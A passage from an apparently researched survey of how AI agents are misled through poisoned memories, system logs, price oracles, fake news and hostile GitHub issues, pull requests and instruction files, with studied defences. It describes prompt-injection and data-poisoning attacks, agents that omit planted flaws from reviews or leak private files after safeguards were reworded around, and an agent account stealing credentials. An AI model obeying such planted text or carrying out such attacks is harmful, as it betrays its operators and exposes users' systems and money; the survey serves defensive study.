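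In Torres and colleagues' experiment, agents usually retrieved the false memories once they were saved. Agents using the GPT and DeepSeek models did so about 94% of the time, though the rate fell as low as 57% in other combinations. On average, the agents acted on the false memories about 60% of the time. If that figure counts only memories the agent had retrieved, as the description of the test suggests, the success rate for the whole attack was somewhat lower. Agents with the most resistant design treated their memories as examples of past work rather than established facts, and acted on the false ones 28% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

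Filters built to catch commands were a poor defence. One detected none of the false memories. Another, which asked a GPT model to look for injections, caught 85% of those written as orders but only 6% of those written as facts or polite requests. Torres and colleagues did better by screening each memory by its source and possible effects, before the agent saves it and again before the agent uses it. This cut the average attack success rate to below 12% with three of the models and to 20% with Llama 3.1 8B, with little loss of ordinary performance.

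However, they tested the screen on attacks they had written themselves. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark with a wider range of attacks, found that filters applied when an agent saves a memory were much less effective against anything subtler than direct corruption. High rates were also reported for an older attack, with over 95% of entries saved and 70% of attacks successful, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the test conditions as idealised.

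For memory, there is decent evidence for each step, at least with email, calendar invites and chat. I expect much the same for forum posts, which are similar, but prices and logs are more of an extrapolation. An agent may replace yesterday's price with today's, which would soon remove a false reading, or it may save a conclusion such as "this token is unstable" and keep it for months. Later news could also help the agent correct a false memory, since the truth about an invented theft would normally come out. Torres and colleagues tested each false memory with a single later request, so their experiment doesn't show how well one survives weeks of contrary news.

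An agent can learn from a feed either by writing its own procedures, which leaves its model unchanged, or through training, which changes the model's weights. Dash and colleagues warn that an agent that writes its own procedures may treat a bad step as proven because it ran without an error, and then build later versions of the procedure around it. Learning through training requires much more, because a developer has to train on the feed, the false material has to get through any filtering, and its effect has to survive the rest of training. The 250-document study supports only the claim that the false material need not be a large share of the data.

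A stored feed can mislead an agent even without an attack. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 documents that had once been correct but were out of date. The outdated document overrode a correct answer in 74 of 83 medical cases, but only 12 of 46 legal cases and 2 of 18 coding cases. If the lending agent saves a genuine warning on Monday and the service fixes the fault on Tuesday, the agent could still pause withdrawals on Friday. Checking the warning's provenance would confirm that it was authentic, so the agent also needs to know when it was written and whether it still holds.

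## False readings in system logs, price feeds and news

A false reading can do damage the first time an agent sees it, before the agent stores anything in memory. The clearest evidence comes from IT operations, where companies use agents to diagnose system failures and choose repairs. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) showed that an outsider could plant a false diagnosis in a system's telemetry and get the agent to recommend a repair that made the system easier to attack. They posted the paper in August 2025 and presented it at USENIX Security in 2026.

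### How a stranger's words get into a log

A service's logs often contain text that visitors sent, which can include usernames, page addresses and browser names. Engineers investigating a fault need this text to see what visitors requested. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on automated intrusion investigation, points out that cloud providers are right to record such text faithfully, but that doing so passes strangers' words to every program that reads the log.

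An operations agent queries the telemetry over several rounds, decides on a cause and submits a repair, which an engineer or another agent then carries out. In the attack, an outsider who has no login and knows nothing about the agent sends faulty requests to the public side of the service. The requests contain text that gives a false but believable cause for the errors they trigger, along with a matching repair. The service logs this text with the errors, and the agent reads it when looking for the cause.

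In a demonstration on a test social network, the agent blamed missing-page errors on an outdated web server and recommended an upgrade from a software source the attacker had named. It also gave the server's exact version number, which it had looked up itself. Pasquini and colleagues found that agents often added true details to the attacker's story. These details can make the story more convincing to human reviewers, since an engineer who checks the version number will find it correct.

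The planted text is mostly false information, but it also suggests a repair, which makes it partly an instruction. Pasquini and colleagues compare the attack to reward hacking, in which an AI system meets its stated objective in an easy way without doing what its designers wanted. An agent told to find a cause and a fix can finish quickly if the log seems to supply both.

### Results of the 180 trials

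Pasquini and colleagues ran the experiment on AIOpsLab, a benchmark that runs realistic applications for operations agents to manage. They tested all 36 combinations of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs, running each five times. The agents proposed the attacker's repair in about 90% of the 180 trials.

| What varied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking service 82% |
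| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Going back to a software version with known flaws 93%, adding a malicious software source 88%, weakening a security setting 88% |

The application mattered more than the agent design, even though Flash supervises the agent's workflow and can draw on past failures. In the hotel service, outsiders could affect only the records of requested web addresses, and the encoding of those addresses garbled the attacker's text. The shop produced a lot of telemetry that outsiders couldn't affect, so the agent was less likely to see a poisoned entry. These features weren't intended as defences, but they suggest that recording less outside text gives some protection.

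Another model, o4-mini, judged whether each proposed repair matched the attacker's. Pasquini and colleagues checked 20 of its judgements by hand and found no mistakes. The 90% figure counts proposals, so it would overstate the harm wherever an engineer reviews and rejects the proposal. The success rate doesn't depend much on the alert that started each trial. When the agent ran on a schedule with no alert, the attack still succeeded in 11 of 15 trials against Flash with GPT-4.1, the most resistant combination.

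Pasquini and colleagues then replaced the false diagnosis with ten familiar kinds of injected command and tested them on the combination that had been easiest to attack, where all ten failed. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of these runs, ignored it in 42.9% and ran out of steps in the rest. The agents were therefore much better at noticing commands in a log than at noticing wrong explanations.

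Software built to detect injections had the same weakness. Two of the three detectors that Pasquini and colleagues tried missed every false diagnosis, and the third caught 15%. None raised a false alarm on clean data. The result for agent memory was similar, with a filter that caught most planted orders but missed nearly all the planted facts.

### Would current agents do better?

GPT-4.1 resisted somewhat better than GPT-4o, and both models are now old, so a current model might do better still, but there is little direct evidence either way. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a survey from November 2026, still relies on the original experiment when it describes attacks through telemetry.

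*SREGym* (2026) shows that newer operations agents, including Claude Code and Codex, still sometimes follow misleading telemetry. The agents diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of faults correctly, depending on the agent and model. Every pairing of agent and model diagnosed fewer faults when the benchmark added unrelated disturbances to the system. The disturbances led agents to wrong theories, and in several cases an agent found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit its theory. Agents tended to recover when they tested their theories. The disturbances weren't designed to deceive, so these results are only indirect evidence about manipulation and don't measure how often a planted diagnosis would work.

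An intruder may also want a security team's agent to overlook an attack. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, had a model read artificial security logs and either classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. In the classification task, plain commands to call an entry harmless never worked, but text presented as coming from a security administrator got 68% of the malicious entries past a model with no added defence. Text that imitated the structure of the log succeeded in only 17% of classifications but in 96% of summaries. Both techniques are close to the agent data injections described earlier.

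Nearly all the altered summaries left out the attack or described it so mildly that a reader would see no need to act. A check that looked only for a wrong verdict, such as calling the entry harmless, would have missed them. Pandey and Bhujang's strongest defence cut the attacks' average success rate across all tasks from 26.6% to 11.8%. They used only GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and warn that real logs are messier than their artificial ones.

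Cisco has already deployed one of these tools for administrators, and some tools can carry out fixes automatically, according to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*. Pasquini and colleagues attacked only isolated test systems, so their results don't show that anyone has attacked a real company this way.

### AIOpsShield, which removes the stranger's words

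Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence called AIOpsShield. Before the agent reads a log, AIOpsShield removes all the text that an outsider could have written, without trying to judge whether it is hostile.

The defender has to find that text first. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends test requests to every public entry point it can find, with a unique marker in each field that a visitor could fill in. It then searches the logs, metrics and traces for the markers to find where visitors can insert text. A language model drafts a template for each kind of affected entry, separating the parts the service generates, such as the time and the error code, from the parts a visitor supplies. No attacker's text is present at this stage, so an attacker can't mislead the model. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates.

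Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield processes telemetry before the agent reads it. When an entry matches a template, the software replaces the visitor's text with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can see that one username caused fifty errors without seeing the username itself. Engineers can read the original log.

When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with the shield in place, none succeeded. To test whether the shield impaired ordinary work, they had the Flash agent attempt 12 repair and diagnosis tasks three times each, with no attack under way. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the shield and 17 of 36 with it.

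That is a very small loss, but the test could hardly have detected a large one. The agent failed five of the 12 tasks every time even without the shield, so the shield could not worsen its results on those. The tasks also involved only two kinds of fault, a wrongly set network port and a missing database user, and an engineer would learn little about either from what a visitor typed. A program that crashes on an unusual character in a customer's name would be a harder case, because the shield would hide the character that caused the crash.

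The shield protects only the writable fields that the defender finds. An attacker who finds one the defender missed gets through, although the defender has the advantage of being able to read the source code. Some entries may also have too little structure for a template to fit, and Pasquini and colleagues recommend that a person check the templates. The second test used the same attacks as the first, so nobody has yet measured how well the shield works against an attacker who knows about it.

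The method works on logs for three reasons, which Pasquini and colleagues identify: an application can produce only a limited range of log entries, the entries have a regular structure, and an engineer seldom needs the visitor's exact words to repair a fault. None of the three applies to forums or news. If software replaced every outsider's words on the DAO's forum with a label, the lending service's agent would learn only that somebody had posted something. The agent could use a defence like this on the service's request logs, but it would need a different one for the forum, because there it needs to read what strangers write.

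Even in logs, templates remove text an attacker has written but don't stop the attacker from changing the counts. A visitor who sends a thousand faulty requests causes a thousand real errors, so the error rate the agent reads is correct. Templates can't show whether that rate means the service is broken.

### Prices that are accurate and misleading

Price feeds show the same problem more clearly, because a price is only a number and has no words to remove. A program on a blockchain can read the ledger but cannot look up a price on an outside exchange, so it depends on an oracle to report one. The oracle problem is that the program has to act on this report but cannot check it against the ledger.

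A faulty, dishonest or compromised oracle may report a price that no market ever showed. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar by replacing a trading agent's data tools with ones that supplied false prices and matching false posts. The agent bought heavily during the fake crash and sold everything the next day, when the false prices recovered. Replacing an agent's tools takes far more access than posting or trading does.

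An oracle may also report correctly on a market that somebody has pushed, as in the manipulative trade described earlier. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Auto.gov*, explain how this can empty a lending service. A borrower deposits tokens as collateral, and the service lends up to a set fraction of their value, called the collateral factor:

borrowing limit = C × P × q

C is the collateral factor, P is the reported price and q is the number of tokens. An attacker temporarily raises the price of the collateral, borrows against the inflated value and never repays. The service keeps the collateral, which is worth only its true price, P_true × q. Walking away from the loan therefore pays whenever

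C × P > P_true, or P / P_true > 1 / C

For the borrower to profit, the reported price has to be more than 1.25 times the true price at a collateral factor of 0.8, and more than double at 0.5. Suppose someone deposits 100 tokens worth $1 each while the feed shows $10. At a factor of 0.8 they can borrow $800, and the lenders lose $700 when the price returns to normal. At 0.5 the loss is $400. These figures leave out the cost of moving the price, which is lower for thinly traded tokens. Xu and colleagues note that these tokens are generally the easiest to manipulate.

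A lending service's agent could easily miss this manipulation, because the loan appears to have ample collateral while the price is high. The shortfall shows only after the price falls back, and by then the borrowed money is gone and pausing withdrawals is too late. Using prices from several markets, or a price averaged over time, makes manipulation more expensive, but averaging also delays the response to a real crash.

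A language model can go wrong even when market activity is genuine and every number is correct. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an experiment in which pricing agents changed their prices after a rival altered only how market data was presented to them.

### Auto.gov, a governance agent trained under attack

Lowering the collateral factor limits the damage from a false price, but it also reduces lending and the service's income. DAOs usually settle this trade-off by discussion and vote, which may take weeks. Xu and colleagues trained an agent, Auto.gov, to settle it instead. Auto.gov is a small neural network with no language model. It learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions in a simulation and favouring those that brought higher rewards.

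The simulated service resembled Aave, a large blockchain lender, and had three pools of tokens. Two held WETH, a form of Ethereum's currency, and USDC, which follows the US dollar. The third held an invented token, TKN, whose price became very unstable late in each run. The agent could raise, lower or keep the collateral factor of each pool. Its reward was the change in the service's net position, N:

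N = F + B − S − D

F is the money available in the pools, B is what borrowers owe, S is what the service owes to depositors and D is the bad debt. The service is insolvent when N falls below zero.

Xu and colleagues trained the agent in two versions of this simulation, one without attacks and one with them. In each attack, TKN's reported price jumped to 200 times its previous level at a random moment, and the simulated user borrowed as much of the other tokens as possible. These attacks often bankrupted the service and ended the run. Training took about 20 minutes on a laptop.

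The agent trained with attacks chose lower collateral factors than the one trained without them. When attacks were possible but rare, the agent kept the factors moderately high, accepting some risk in return for more lending. It usually ended up giving TKN the lowest factor, as a human risk manager would want, though sometimes only towards the end of a run. In the well-trained runs that Xu and colleagues present, the service finished with a larger net position than an identical one whose factors stayed at 0.8.

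This evidence is limited because Xu and colleagues picked each of those runs from among the higher-scoring ones, so the comparison doesn't show how often a trained agent would do badly. The baseline was also easy to beat, because it kept lending 80% of the value of TKN while the token was unstable and under attack. A lower fixed factor for TKN might have done as well as the agent, but the paper doesn't test one.

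The agent may have learned only to lend more cautiously because some prices are false. This is the simpler explanation, and the results also don't show that the agent learned to recognise a false price. Caution may well be more dependable than recognition, since it works even when a false price looks normal. But the agent learned it by training on a particular rate and kind of attack, and an agent that expects few attacks will set its factors too high if there are many.

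In the simulation, a single user represents the whole market and follows fixed rules, even when attacking, so no attacker studies the agent's habits and waits for a good moment. The price jump costs nothing and has no explanation. The simulation also omits settings that real services can adjust, such as the bonus for people who repay failing loans and take the collateral. Xu and colleagues acknowledge most of these simplifications and suggest letting the simulated users learn too, which would be a much better test of an agent that has to face intelligent opponents.

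In *From Rules to Rewards*, Qu, Gogol and colleagues (2025) later used nearly four years of Aave's real records to train agents to set interest rates, and examined how they would have responded to events such as the May 2021 market crash. Their best agent adjusted rates earlier and more smoothly than Aave's own rules did. These events were genuine market shocks, not manipulated prices, so the study doesn't test an attack, as the more artificial Auto.gov does. Past records also can't show how borrowers would have behaved at different rates.

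### The false Associated Press tweet of 2013

Programs were reacting to false news long before language models existed. At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, the Associated Press's Twitter account falsely reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). Hackers had taken over the account. US prosecutors later attributed the intrusion to a member of the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported the Syrian government, according to the US Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*.

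The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost $136.5 billion of its value in three minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 143.5 points, or 0.98%. Both figures come from Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*, which cites Reuters data for the first. The AP issued a correction at 1:12 p.m., according to its own story in The Washington Times (2013), and share prices soon recovered. The $136.5 billion was a brief fall in the market value of all the shares in the index, not the amount investors lost. The people who sold near the bottom lost money, and those who bought from them gained.

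This is the standard example of machines trading on false news, but their role in it is uncertain. Some trading programs could certainly read news by then. Fortune's *tweet retreat did high frequency reading crash the market* (2013) describes Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters services that scored the words in news articles as good or bad so that programs could trade on them. But a Thomson Reuters manager quoted in Shine's *Computers on autopilot trading rattle Dow Jones* said his company's service did not include Twitter.

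Some experts quoted in the same article thought that programs had caused the crash by reading the tweet and selling. Others thought that human traders had briefly stopped buying to read it, and that programs had sold when they detected the drop in buying. The University at Buffalo (2015), in an article on later research into the episode, concedes that nobody knows for sure.

The second explanation is more worrying for monitoring agents. If it is right, some programs never read the false report. They read an accurate price that had moved because other people believed the report. An agent that read the tweet and then checked the market for confirmation would have found prices falling, and might have treated the drop as independent evidence even though the tweet had caused it. Checking the tweet's source would not have helped, because it did come from the AP's real account, which had been hacked.

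### Trading agents that read the news

Today's agents clearly read the news, and researchers can measure what they do next. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o-mini and gave it news and real market data for 15 American stocks. They then added a single invented news item and counted the attack as successful if the agent changed its order. The agent's decision stayed the same in all 150 control runs, which had no false item.

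Invented news changed the decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for injected commands. The operations agents showed the same pattern. Reports of a specific event changed the decision most often, at 79%, and vague claims about market mood least often, at 51%. Two invented reports of misconduct by company executives changed the decision for every stock in every run. In a smaller test on three stocks, adding as many as 240 ordinary headlines made no difference. However, those headlines were general market news, and none contradicted the false report, as genuine coverage of the same company probably would.

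Wang and Saxena found that the agent responded more to signs of credibility, such as an attribution to officials, than to the claim itself. In one case, removing such a sign cut the success rate from 100% to zero. In this part of the study, they tested each report five times on a single stock, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The weakness is still plausible because real breaking news has the same features, and an agent that ignored them would miss real events.

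Using larger models helped only partly. Five strong attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. GPT-5 did not act on an invented arrest when it had no stake in the company, but often did when it had one. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every false item labelled as adversarial, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. No real attacker would add such a label, so tests that include one can make a model look much safer than it is. All these models now have successors. The tests on the newer models used attacks that had already worked well on GPT-4o-mini, so the percentages apply to strong attacks, not average ones.

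*AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports a lower rate from an experiment called AutoRedTrader, in which 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision but only 26.7% changed the trade. Wang and Saxena found that a cautious trading mode cut the average attack success rate from 70% to 28%. The mode gave complete protection for three of the five stocks tested and none for the other two.

A false signal can also change an agent's decision without causing a loss. A false item typically led Wang and Saxena's agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in buying power, but one such trade had little effect on the final balance and, on average, raised it slightly. Agents that received false good news day after day ended up with more money on average, because they bought shares in a period when most of the stocks in the test rose, but they also took on risks that their owners had not chosen.

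*TradeTrap* found that a trading agent earned less with false news than with no news at all. Over one month of past market data, the agent made 11.59% with genuine news, 7.81% with no news and 5.26% with false news. The experiment covered only that month and left out trading fees, and the same mistakes might have raised returns in a different month.

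## Fake and hostile repository events

On a code-hosting site, a stranger's post can start an agent that reads the post and has permissions the stranger doesn't have. A trading agent, by contrast, sees a false headline only when it next checks the news.

A code repository contains a program's files and the history of changes to them. On GitHub, the main site for open-source software, anyone with an account can normally post to a public repository by opening an issue, which reports a bug or requests a feature. They can also open a pull request, which proposes a change to the code and has a title and description. Outsiders usually prepare the change in a fork, their own copy of the repository, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the original.

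Projects automate much of the work that follows. With GitHub Actions, maintainers write workflows, which are lists of steps that run when a chosen event occurs, such as a new pull request. A workflow gets an access token that may let it post comments, apply labels or change files on the project's behalf. It may also have passwords for other services.

Some workflows now include an agent that sorts issues, reviews pull requests or repairs failing tests. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) counted about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's agent in September 2026, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's and 1,600 that referred to Google's. When such a workflow starts on every new issue, anyone who can open an issue can trigger the agent and write part of what it reads. The agent then acts with the project's token, so a stranger can influence how the token is used without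 stealing it.

### Hostile text, false descriptions and fake activity

A stranger can open a real issue and put a command in it. GitHub's record of the event is correct, and the attack works only if the agent obeys the text. This is ordinary instruction injection, except that the attacker can also choose when the agent runs.

The description of a change can also be false. A pull request presented as a spelling correction may change how a program checks passwords, and a comment inside the code may call a faulty check safe. If someone described a pull request as an urgent fix for a theft in progress, the lending service's agent might pause withdrawals even though the change did nothing. The author's name on a change may be false too. In May 2026, attackers pushed 5,718 malicious commits, or recorded changes, to 5,561 repositories within six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Megalodon GitHub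 Attack Targets 5,561 Repos with Malicious CI/CD Workflows* (2026). They used throwaway accounts and forged author names such as "build-bot", which a reader could mistake for the project's own automation.

Fake activity can mislead without any false statements. For example, someone can buy stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, to make a project look popular or trustworthy. A filter that looks for commands would not detect this, and neither would a reviewer who compared the code with its description.

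### How many workflows are open to strangers

In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched for workflows that expose a model to hostile text. They use the term "agentic workflow injection" for cases where an outsider's text in an issue, pull request or comment enters a model's prompt and influences what the workflow does.

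The flaw takes two forms. In prompt-to-agent injection, the text reaches an agent that can act by itself, for example by editing files or running commands. In prompt-to-script injection, a script acts on the model's answer. OpenAI's repository for its coding agent, Codex, had both forms. A workflow put the title and text of each new issue into the agent's prompt, asked for suitable labels and passed the answer to a script that applied them. OpenAI acknowledged the report.

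Projects build workflows from reusable components called actions. Wang and colleagues first examined 1,033 actions that appeared to be AI-assisted. They used a model to extract each action's properties from its published description, then checked a sample of 100 by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. Of the 1,033 actions, 160 ran agents, 572 only asked a model for text, and 301 used no language model. Only 21 had a setting that controlled who could start them. The others may still be safe, since a project can restrict access elsewhere in its workflow. The setting also doesn't guarantee safety, since OpenAI's labelling workflow used it to allow everyone.

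The researchers then wrote a program, TaintAWI, that traces data from step to step through workflow files. It marks text as tainted if an outsider can write it. If tainted text enters a model's prompt, the program treats the model's answer as tainted too. It reports a workflow when no effective check stops an outsider from starting it and either tainted text can reach an agent's prompt or a tainted answer can reach a command that changes something.

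Wang and colleagues ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It found a path for outside text in 881 of them, but an effective guard blocked the path in 362. The researchers reviewed the remaining 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable (3.7% of all the workflows) and 23 false alarms. A manual review can show that a stranger's text reaches the model and that the workflow could then do harm, but not how often the model would follow instructions in that text. The count may also be a little low, because the researchers found 13 real flaws in a sample of 400 warnings that other scanners had raised and TaintAWI had not.

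Most of the 496 cases didn't involve an agent with its own tools. Prompt-to-script injection was possible in 419 cases and prompt-to-agent injection in 103, with 26 counted in both groups. The ai-inference action, which only returns a model's answer, accounted for 393 cases. The workflow still reads a stranger's post, makes a decision and acts on it, but a script carries out the action. Issues were by far the most common entry point, at 429 cases. The workflow could change something on GitHub in 391 cases, though the change might be as minor as a label, and could run commands or other tools in 307.

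The breakdown by action suggests that access controls matter a lot. Anthropic's Claude Code action appeared in 5,212 workflows but only 13 of the confirmed cases, while ai-inference appeared in 795 workflows and 393 confirmed cases. People without write access can start Anthropic's action only if the project opts in, whereas ai-inference has no such control. The two actions also do different jobs, so the control may not explain the whole difference. It is still an important safeguard because, as The Hacker News reports, workflows using Anthropic's action can by default read and change code, issues and pull requests.

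Nobody had previously reported 343 of the flaws. Wang and colleagues prioritised 187 in repositories that looked active, but 102 of those offered no private way to report a problem. They formally reported the other 85. By the time they published, they had heard back about 26, and 24 had been accepted or fixed. A flaw of this kind has damaged at least one project, the coding agent Cline. Hostile text in an issue was one step in an attack that led to an unauthorised release of Cline's software in February 2026.

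### GitInject's tests on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues tested what happens when the hostile text reaches the model. For each test, they created a repository, installed a real workflow, submitted the attack through GitHub and then deleted the repository. They used five workflows, two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every scenario suited every workflow, so the eleven scenarios produced 23 pairings of scenario and workflow. They counted a pairing as a success if the attack worked against at least one of the models tested.

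| Aim of the attack | Where the hostile text was | Scenarios | Successful pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | Project instruction file | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Steal a credential | Pull request description | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Steal a credential | Issue | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Make a reviewer miss a flaw | Project instruction file | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Make a reviewer miss a flaw | Pull request description | 1 | 2 of 3 |
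| List the owner's private repositories | Issue | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Run up the owner's bill | Pull request description | 1 | 4 of 4 |

The instruction file was the most dangerous channel. Many projects keep a file of instructions for coding agents, which the agent's software loads as guidance from the owner. In the tested workflows, the software loaded the version in the pull request, which a stranger could have written, so the model could not distinguish the stranger's guidance from the owner's. The error occurred before the model read anything, as it does when a developer wrongly marks a log as trusted.

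Four scenarios tested attempts to distort the agent's judgement. In the Claude version, a pull request added a security module containing a deliberate flaw, along with an instruction file that falsely excluded that kind of flaw from the reviewer's job. Claude followed the file, commented on minor matters and described the flawed part as properly handled. Without the file, it reported the flaw. Another scenario used a false notice in the pull request's description for the same purpose.

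These attacks succeeded in five of six pairings, but individual models differed. With the false guidance in the instruction file, seven of the nine models missed the flaw, and only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted. With the false notice in the description, only GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash missed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model tested, ignored the description but followed the file. So newer models were much better at ignoring a false notice in a stranger's description, while their resistance to a false instruction file varied by company.

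Each attack gave the same result in all five runs on a given model, and rewording two of the attacks ten times made no difference with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But five runs is a small sample, and the researchers calculated that an attack that failed all five times might still succeed as often as 43% of the time. They also changed one setting in Google's workflow to an option that Google documents with a security warning. The companies may have fixed some of the flaws since.

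A missed flaw is hard to detect because the agent's review looks normal apart from the omission, much like the altered security summaries in the previous section. Isbarov and colleagues used a model to judge whether each review had missed the flaw, then checked every verdict themselves.

The usual safeguards gave only limited protection against these attacks. Removing the agent's riskier tools stopped four of the nine attacks that arrived by pull request, but none of the four that targeted its judgement. Preventing the agent from merging code didn't correct its reviews either, although a person would then have a chance to notice the flaw. Removing all files of the type used for instructions stopped six of the nine attacks, including three of the four on judgement, but the agent then failed one of five ordinary reviewing tasks. Refusing to run for outsiders stopped all nine because they all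 came from outsiders, but honest outsiders would lose the automated review too.

Isbarov and colleagues also checked whether simulated tests would have predicted their results. AgentDojo, the benchmark behind the 0.2% success rate reported earlier, missed 10 of the 14 attack variants that worked on live workflows, because it doesn't reproduce the files and credentials on a real machine. It also predicted success for 8 of the 55 that failed. In another experiment, hostile text in the log of a failed test worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but never from an outsider's account, because GitHub didn't start the workflow. An attack's success rate on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular workflow is safe.

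### GitLost

GitHub now offers its own product, Agentic Workflows, for running agents in response to events. *GitLost*, a July 2026 report by Levi from the security company Noma, describes how an issue on a public repository caused such an agent to reveal the contents of a private one. Assigning an issue started the workflow. The agent could read the issue and the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and could post a public comment.

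The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. After an automated process assigned it, the agent treated the request as legitimate, fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but Levi got past them by varying the wording.

Noma demonstrated the flaw on its own repositories, and there is no known case of anyone exploiting it. The attack also depended on whoever set up the workflow giving the agent access to private repositories, without which it would have had nothing to leak. But that access can be useful, because an agent that answers questions about one program may well need to consult another.

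### Attacks that only look like attacks on agents

Many workflows have ordinary script flaws. Typically, a workflow copies text from a post into a command, and the computer runs part of that text as code, whether or not an AI model reads the post.

Large attacks have worked without deceiving a model. In November 2026, attackers used 4,837 compromised accounts to open pull requests across 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that their program for stealing passwords and cloud credentials ran in more than 1,800 repositories, about 3% of the number targeted. Because the accounts belonged to other people, a workflow that trusted established users might have trusted these too.

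Sometimes the agent is the attacker. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) describes an account named hackerbot-claw that presented itself as an autonomous security research agent. Over eight days in February 2026, it ran its own code in several projects' workflows and stole credentials. An advisory published by Openwall (2026) attributes the compromises to familiar mistakes, such as running code from strangers' pull requests with the project's privileges and failing to check who had started a workflow. At least one targeted workflow used a model, Claude. Orca Security lists an attempted prompt injection against that workflow, whose defences detected and blocked it.

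One way to classify these cases is by whether the attack would still work if a fixed program replaced the model. The November campaign and most of hackerbot-claw's attacks would still work, so counting them as attacks on AI agents would exaggerate how often criminals manipulate agents. GitLost would fail, because it depended on a model interpreting a plausible request and complying with it. Prompt-to-script injection is a borderline case, since carelessly written scripts are an old problem but the attacker reaches the script through a model's answer.

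The distinction between script flaws and agent flaws matters less to a maintainer choosing what to fix first, because both often arise when strangers can start a workflow that has valuable permissions. Restricting who can start the workflow helps with both kinds of flaw, while training a better model helps only with agent flaws.

### Six million suspected fake stars

In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024. They identified 6.0 million suspected fake stars, roughly 2% of the about 326 million stars in the records, and 18,617 repositories that had apparently run campaigns to get them.

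The StarScout program looks for accounts that star a single repository and then do almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories at around the same time. A group of at least *n* accounts and *m* repositories fits the second pattern if every repository received stars from at least *ρn* of the accounts within a period Δ*t*. In a small example, three repositories each get stars from at least two of the same three accounts within 30 days.

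Honest users can fit either pattern by chance, so StarScout ignores repositories with fewer than 50 suspicious stars, a common minimum order from sellers. It also tries to exclude popular projects that fake accounts starred only to look normal. When He and colleagues tested it on a known malware campaign, it detected 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. Suspected repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub far more often than others. This supports the method but doesn't prove that any particular star was fake.

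Fake stars became much more common in 2024. Most of them promoted short-lived repositories that spread malware. One such repository was presented as a blockchain application, but its code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it, and at least 109 of its 111 stars were probably fake. Most of the other fake stars promoted AI, blockchain and similar projects. Fake stars attracted real attention to a project for less than two months and became a liability after that.

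Software for building agents also shows odd patterns in its stars. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, examined 15 agent frameworks and flagged a star if at least two of three conditions held: the account was new, its profile was empty, and the star came in a sudden burst. They flagged 27.7% of the stars for Langflow and 16.8% for AutoGPT. Flagged stars weren't necessarily bought, because a surge in popularity also brings in new users in bursts. AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in one month after demonstrations of it spread on social media.

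Earlier research cited by He and colleagues shows that people use stars when choosing software. Neither study of stars tested an agent, so although fake stars are proven to distort a feed, they are not proven to manipulate agents. An agent might give weight to a star count because people do so in the text it learned from, or it might ignore the count and read the code. Researchers could find out by offering an agent the same repositories with different numbers of stars.

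### What GitHub has changed

GitHub's main defence is to search for flaws before attackers find them. Its scanner, CodeQL, examines code without running it. After extending CodeQL to cover workflows, GitHub said it had helped secure more than 75 workflows in open-source projects and disclosed more than 90 flaws. That work dealt with ordinary script flaws.

In July 2026, GitHub added a CodeQL check for system prompt injection, in which outside text gets into a model's standing instructions. The check covers JavaScript and TypeScript programs, according to the release notes for CodeQL 2.26.0. It should help developers who build AI applications in those languages, but the workflows that Wang and colleagues studied are configuration files that combine prompts, settings and scripts. When they gave CodeQL the location of each action's prompt, it found 76 of their 496 cases. It found none of the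 prompt-to-script cases, because it stopped tracking data that had reached the model. The comparison favours TaintAWI because the 496 cases were ones TaintAWI had already found.

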